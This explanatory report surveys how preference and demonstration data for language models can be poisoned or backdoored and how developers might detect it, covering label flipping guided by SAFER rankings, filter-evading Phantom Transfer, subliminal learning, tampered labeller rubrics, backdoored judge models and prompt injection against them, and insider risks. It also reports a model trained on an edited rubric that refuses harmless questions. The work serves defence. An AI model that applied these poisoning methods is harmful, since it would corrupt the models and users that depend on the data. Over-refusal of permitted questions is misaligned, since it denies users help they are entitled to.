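Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used the internal activity of reward models to find the preference pairs that matter most for safety. They trained two small Llama models as reward models on about 102,000 safety pairs, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the reward model's internal activity using at most 64 of 16,384 features at a time. Many of these features correspond to ideas a person can name, such as data privacy or refusing to help with a crime.

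To find the features related to safety, they compared each feature's total activity in the chosen answers, *h*⁺, with its total in the rejected answers, *h*⁻:

*s* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / (*h*⁺ + *h*⁻ + C)

C is a constant that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature's activity totals 900 in the chosen answers and 300 in the rejected ones, and C is 400, then *s* is 0.375. GPT-4o rated how relevant the features with the largest positive or negative scores were to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 of them.

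Each answer then gets a score, calculated by subtracting the activity of its unsafe features from that of its safe features and dividing the result by the answer's length. The pair's score is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A high score means that training on the pair strongly encourages safe behaviour, while a negative score means that the chosen answer looks less safe than the rejected one.

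Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave scores of 93.0 and 94.3. These gains are small and came from cleaning ordinary data, so they don't show that the method finds deliberate poison.

The search might find flipped labels, because flipping a label swaps the two answers and reverses the sign of the pair's score. A pair that scored 6 would score −6 and drop to the bottom of the list, provided the reward model used for the search had not also learned the poison. To reduce that risk, the developer could train the reward model on older data from another supplier. Pairs with scores near zero would barely move, but flipping them also does less damage.

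The same ranking would help an attacker. When Shi and colleagues flipped the labels of the top 0.5%, or about 510 pairs, the smaller model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while flipping the same number at random did no harm. The targeted flips hardly changed the model's score for ordinary chat, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage.

### Harmful prompts that belong in the data

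Harmlessness data is harder to search for poison than most data because it is meant to contain harmful requests. A filter for harmful prompts would flag most of the dataset, and a filter for harmful answers would flag many unpoisoned pairs, because one answer in each pair is supposed to be worse.

The labels don't settle whether a pair is poisoned either. In one ordinary pair from SAFER's data, a user asks how to exploit someone's personal information without getting caught. The chosen answer explains how to cover one's tracks, while the rejected answer advises against it. This pair looks just like a poisoned one, although nobody planted it for the experiment.

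In the other pair, a user asks how to turn a copyrighted cartoon into an animated GIF for personal use. The chosen answer helps and mentions that the legal position is unclear, while the rejected answer refuses. Many people would call that label correct, since the refusal is excessive. But SAFER scores this pair −3.94 and the personal-information pair −2.28, so it ranks the more defensible label as more suspicious. A developer who deleted every pair like the GIF one would train a model that refuses too much.

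A simple label flip is especially hard to find in such data. Kusaka and colleagues point out that an annotator who only chooses between answers leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged. A filter that examines only the text would therefore detect nothing. Disagreement from a second labeller would not be clear evidence of poisoning, because a second labeller would often disagree with honest workers too.

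### Poison that survives the filters

*Phantom Transfer* is named after an attack in which even the text of the poisoned examples looks harmless. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to about 52,000 ordinary prompts. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. For example, when asked for three things people forget when planning a party, the model answered "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords."

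Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. The researchers measured it by asking 50 versions of questions like "Name your favourite country" and counting how often the model named the target. No filter based on word counts or an AI judge caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as they flag in clean data. Four filters that look for outliers in the examples' representations, including spectral signatures, generally did little better than deleting examples at random.

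The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after some of these defences.

| Target | 10% deleted at random | Judge told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Paraphrasing cut three of the four preferences by half or more but didn't remove them, and it means rewriting everything the developer paid people to write. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal, which is fair for the judge in most cases but understates the effect of paraphrasing.

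The attack needs far more data than an annotator could supply. In most of the experiments, the entire dataset was poisoned. Success depended on the poisoning rate, not the number of examples. The attack worked about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. At that 40% rate, an attacker would need to poison 400,000 examples in a purchase of one million. In a version where mentioning Reagan triggered the model to favour Catholicism, half the dataset was poisoned.

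Someone who controls a vendor or publishes a free dataset could reach such rates if the developer trained on that data alone. Mixing in data from other suppliers would weaken this attack but would do little against 50 demonstrations with a secret trigger. The filters have a better chance of finding those demonstrations, though, because they contain a visible bad answer.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should combine audits of the data with tests of the trained model and records of where each example came from. When they questioned trained models directly, the answers raised suspicion every time after the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

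### Records that tie examples to workers

A useful provenance record lists the account that wrote each prompt, the account that wrote or ranked the answers, the reviewer, the time of every change, and the project. The developer needs an identifier for each worker that stays the same across deliveries, but doesn't need the workers' names.

Such records make a mediocre filter much more powerful. In the example at the start of this section, suppose one account produced 2,500 of the 100,000 demonstrations and poisoned 250 of them. The filter would flag about 247 of that account's examples, including false alarms, but only about 25 from an honest account of the same size. The developer could discard all 2,500, including the 25 poisoned examples that the filter missed.

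An attacker with many accounts could avoid this. If the dataset came from 1,000 accounts with 100 examples each, and 250 of those accounts each contributed one poisoned example, the hostile accounts would average 1.9 flags each and the honest accounts 1. That difference is too small to identify the hostile accounts, but the attacker would have to control 250 of them.

Developers can also use records to detect changes made after a worker submits an example. When the worker submits it, the platform calculates a hash, a short code derived from the example's exact contents. The developer calculates the hash again on delivery, and any change to the text or label gives a different code. Promptfoo, which sells tools for testing AI security, recommends cryptographically versioning preference data and restricting who can alter it at each stage. Promptfoo gives this advice in response to the tampered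 training software that Entezami and Naseh tested. A developer could detect that tampering by checking the hashes again as the data enters training.

Hashes would have let customers check their deliveries after the Mercor breach without relying on the vendor's investigation. But the vendor has to store the hashes where an intruder with access to the platform can't replace them. Hashes also don't protect against a worker who submits poisoned data, since an example that was poisoned before it was hashed will still match its hash.

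Suppose a user reports that a released model gives insecure advice whenever a prompt mentions Larkspur. The developer can search its data for the word, find the accounts that submitted the bad answers, and check everything else those accounts submitted, including work with other triggers. It can also ask the vendor which other accounts shared a device or payment method with them, and whether one reviewer approved most of the poison. If the accounts were rented, their registered owners may know nothing about the poison, but the developer can still remove the data.

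To repair the model itself, the developer has to train it further or return to a copy saved before the poison entered training. If the developer recorded when each example entered training, they can tell how far back to go.

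## Replacing outside workers with AI feedback and in-house staff

A developer that can't reliably find poison in purchased data could buy less data and have a model or its own employees write some of the labels and demonstrations instead. Both options take work away from annotators the developer doesn't know, but they give more influence to anyone who can tamper with the labelling model or get hired.

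### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to be harmless without human labels showing which answers were harmful. They wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles and had models apply them in two stages.

In the first stage, a model writes the demonstrations. The team gave harmful requests to a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The team then asked it to criticise its answer, and it replied that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. They collected four revisions for each request, choosing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the results.

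In the second stage, a labelling model replaces the annotator who ranks answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful request. The labelling model then reads the conversation, one of the principles, and the answers as options A and B. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

The labelling model's probabilities for A and B serve as the label. If it gives A 70% and B 30%, training pushes the reward model to score A about 0.85 points above B, because the sigmoid of 0.85 is about 0.7. When the labelling model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%, so the team restricted them to between 40% and 60%. No single label then pushes the reward model towards a gap of more than about 0.4 points, which would also limit the effect of a corrupted label.

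AI labels would block the SUDO attack in its original form, as would having a different person rank the answers. An annotator could still write harmful requests that end in SUDO, but an uncompromised labelling model would usually mark the safer answer as better.

### The human data that remains

People still supplied much of the data for Constitutional AI. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so about 43% of the comparisons came from people. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful requests, and a model generated the other 140,335. Workers from Surge AI made more than 18,000 judgements to compare the finished models. An annotator on the helpfulness project could still have flipped labels to favour longer answers or a particular company.

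Google researchers later used AI feedback for helpfulness and summarising as well, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a hybrid method that restores human feedback because AI feedback alone sometimes made answers less correct.

Developers rarely publish how much of their feedback comes from people. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists both human feedback and Constitutional AI among the models' training methods, and paid contractors among the data sources. Mercor's sales also show that AI developers still buy a great deal of human work.

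Those sales don't show how much of the money developers spent on preference labels. Developers may have replaced much of the ranking work with AI feedback while spending more on expert demonstrations, tasks and rubrics. An expert's rubric can have far more influence than an expert's label, because a model may apply the rubric to thousands of answers.

### Tampering with the labeller's instructions

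*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who can reword a labelling model's rubric but can't change the model or the answers it reads. The edited rubric had to perform about as well as the original on a benchmark, which is how a developer would normally check it, but produce worse labels on a different set of conversations, the target data.

The table shows how often three labelling models agreed with human labels in the most successful harmlessness test. The researchers developed the edited rubric on Qwen3-14B and then used it unchanged with the other two models.

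| Labelling model | Benchmark, original rubric | Benchmark, edited rubric | Target data, original rubric | Target data, edited rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68.6% | 70.6% | 82.6% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 59.7% | 68.2% | 82.2% | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 68.9% | 73.1% | 54.3% |

A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have thought the edit was an improvement, even though Qwen's labels on the target data had become little better than guesses. Reading the rubric might not have revealed the problem either, because human judges in blind comparisons tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals, though each comparison had only 30 evaluations. The drop in agreement was smaller for helpfulness, at most 9.5 percentage points.

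Models trained on the bad labels also did worse, winning only 40% to 42% of comparisons on the target data against models trained on labels from the original rubric. In one example, the edited rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice, and the trained model began refusing harmless questions. Users would quickly notice those refusals. The experiments didn't test whether an edited rubric could plant a secret trigger.

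Common safeguards gave uneven protection. A majority vote among three labelling models reduced the largest loss only from 27.9 points to 25.7, because all three followed the same rubric. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark cut the loss in one helpfulness test from 9.5 points to 4.3 but did not reduce the loss in the harmlessness test in the table.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that replacing a bad rubric doesn't undo the bias in a model already trained with it. However, a developer who kept the answer pairs and an earlier copy of the model could relabel the pairs and retrain from that copy.

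Human annotators might have questioned a strange rule in one of Scale's public manuals, but a labelling model may apply it to every pair. However, a rubric is a short document, so a developer can restrict who edits it, keep every version, and require a second person to approve each change. This is much easier than supervising thousands of contractors.

### Attacks on the labelling model and what it reads

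A labelling model can itself have a backdoor. *BadJudge* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data for a model that compares pairs of answers raised the attack success rate to 98.8%. The attack was less reliable in other tests. An attacker with the greatest access, using a rare word as the trigger, raised the success rate from 22.5% to 95%, but the model's accuracy on clean data fell from about 79% to 54%, which a developer should notice. With less access, the same trigger raised the success rate by at most 12.5 percentage points.

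According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the *BadJudge* attacker controls both the labelling model and the model being evaluated. An annotator has much less control and, when a developer's own model writes the answers, can introduce a trigger only through the prompts. If the labelling model had learned to favour bad answers whenever a prompt mentioned Larkspur, and only one prompt in 10,000 did, about 100 pairs in a set of a million could be mislabelled as a result.

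An attacker can also manipulate a labelling model that hasn't been tampered with, through the text it reads. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) examines attacks in which extra text in one answer changes the judge model's verdict. An annotator who writes prompts could try something similar, since the labelling model reads the whole conversation. But a prompt with instructions to the labelling model would look odd to a human reviewer, so the attack is most likely to work where no person reads the prompts.

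### Subliminal learning

Another risk is that a model used to produce training data may pass on traits that nobody can see in the data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

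The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when, for example, a Qwen model learned from GPT-4.1's numbers. This is probably because copies of one base model have the same accidental links between numbers and animals, so a student trained to imitate the numbers also moves towards the teacher's preference.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. After learning from the numbers of a teacher told to love Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. But the effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and Qwen became less likely to name some animals, including elephants and dogs. When the researchers trained a simple classifier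 to tell one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, it did barely better than chance, so a developer would struggle to filter them out.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters, so a developer who uses that method may face much less risk. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt.

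The effect can transmit a backdoor as well as a preference. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, which the teachers did 95.5% of the time. Students trained on about 90,000 of the teachers' number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others.

Those students learned from the teachers' probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than the text alone. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17%. They call their results an existence proof and don't claim that the effect matters in commercial training. Still, if a developer found the Larkspur backdoor, deleted every example that mentioned it, and then used the old model to generate training data for a new one built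 on the same base, the old model might pass on a weak version of the backdoor.

The Phantom Transfer attack, which builds on subliminal learning, also works between different model families. In one test by Draganov and colleagues, a Qwen3 model trained on data written by Gemma-3 named Ronald Reagan in its answers to 96% of the questions. Mixing in enough clean data would weaken the attack.

### Hidden traits in labels and scores

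A labelling model writes no text for the student to imitate, so it has less opportunity to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could pass one on just by choosing between answers. A neutral Qwen model wrote several lists of numbers for each prompt. For each list, the researchers calculated how much more likely a second copy of the model was to produce it when told to love a particular animal. They marked the list with the largest increase as better and the one with the smallest as worse.

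After DPO on these labels, the researchers compared the student with a control model on 50 questions about its favourite animal. The student gave the target animal a higher probability than the control did on 96% of the questions for lions and 80% for cats, but only 44% for pandas.

The method differs from ordinary AI feedback, in which a model reads two answers and picks the better one. When Magistrali and colleagues tried ordinary feedback with a judge biased only by its instructions, the labels didn't move the student towards the target animal. A judge fine-tuned to prefer that animal had some effect for lions and pandas, but almost none for cats.

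In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect with scores instead of labels. They used GRPO to train small Llama and Qwen models to write invented syllables or numbers, while a judge with a favourite animal scored the results. The trained models picked up the preference in 17 of 48 setups at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one in 20 of those findings may be false. The effects were small. In one example they give for scale, the relative likelihood of two animals' names changed by about 7%.

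Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. A developer could reduce this risk by choosing a labelling model from a different family than the one in training, though that may mean depending on another company's model. Changing the labelling model wouldn't protect against a tampered rubric, since the edited rubric in Ding and colleagues' test misled models from three families.

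### Hiring annotators and recording employees

The other way to avoid outside workers is to employ annotators directly. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, built a large in-house team. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that the company had laid off about 500 of these workers, roughly a third of the team, and planned to hire more specialists. A developer that cuts its own staff loses people who know how the work was done, as it would if a vendor closed. Some may leave angry and with detailed knowledge of the rubrics.

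Meta tried to collect data from employees who weren't annotators. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative to teach its models "how people actually complete everyday tasks using computers". The programme recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks and what was on employees' screens, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Employees protested, and some circulated a petition. HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) reports that by early June, Meta had let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes and offered limited opt-outs to people with sensitive work.

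Later that month, Meta discovered that anyone in the company could open some of the data. *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this data included employees' AI prompts, performance data and private conversations. Meta said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly, but it paused the programme while it investigated. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

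The leak let people read the data, but Landymore doesn't report that anyone could change it. However, an employee in the programme could have poisoned an agent without tampering with any files, by deliberately doing tasks badly while a trigger was on the screen. In Boisvert and colleagues' retail experiment, 100 poisoned recordings out of 4,000 were enough to plant a backdoor. Meta's recordings were probably more varied, so an attacker might have needed more. The programme began around the time Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people, when more employees than usual might have had a grudge.

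### Vetting, cost and expertise

An employer can interview an annotator, check references and see who is doing the work, whereas a vendor's identity checks may miss someone using a rented account. Direct employment also removes the subcontractors between the developer and the worker. But North Korean IT workers have obtained jobs at many large companies, so hiring checks can fail too, particularly for remote staff.

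Each member of an in-house team may also label a larger share of the data. If 20 full-time employees each labeled 1,000 pairs a week, they could label a million pairs in 50 weeks. Each would supply 5% of the labels, which is the poisoning rate used to plant the SUDO backdoor in the chat model. An employee may also know which model the data will train, which items are gold questions, and whether the developer reuses prompts for PPO. The developer can limit this risk by withholding those details from annotators and by having different people write the prompts and rank the answers.

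Employees usually cost more than outside workers. At Anthropic's 2022 rates for red teaming on Mechanical Turk, labelling a million pairs would cost about $600,000 to $750,000, or 60 to 75 cents a pair. If we assume an employee costs $60 an hour and labels 25 pairs an hour, a million pairs would cost $2.4 million. An AI labeller at an assumed one cent a pair would cost $10,000, and its price could be many times higher and still be the lowest of the three.

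Neither AI feedback nor in-house staff can easily replace the range of experts a large vendor provides. A developer can hire a few chemists, but it may not have enough work to employ a specialist in every branch of chemistry. An AI labeller covers every subject, but it is least useful when the model doesn't know the answer and the developer needs an expert. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep buying expert demonstrations, which are also the data a lone worker can poison most easily.

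### Human labels as a check on the labelling model

AI feedback is a good replacement for outside workers in routine ranking. A lone annotator no longer controls labels directly, and the developer can rerun the model on any suspicious pair. But a compromised model or rubric can affect every label, while a hostile annotator affects only a small share. If another copy of the same model checks the labels, it may make the same mistakes.

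A developer can test for this by having people label a random sample of the pairs without seeing the AI's choices. A sample of 100 pairs would be enough to detect a drop as large as Qwen's in Ding and colleagues' harmlessness test, because chance would usually move the result by only about five points. A sample of 1,000 would be safer for detecting the largest helpfulness drop, from 62% to 52%.

The sample has to come from the conversations the AI is labelling, since a separate benchmark can miss the problem. Even such a sample would do little to expose a rare secret trigger, because a small one would contain too few triggered pairs to stand out.

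The people also have to do the labelling themselves. If contractors paste the pairs into a chatbot, as some on OpenAI's projects apparently did, the developer may be comparing one model's labels with another's, or with the same model's. Supervised employees would be better suited to this job. At 25 pairs an hour, one person could label the sample of 1,000 in a week.
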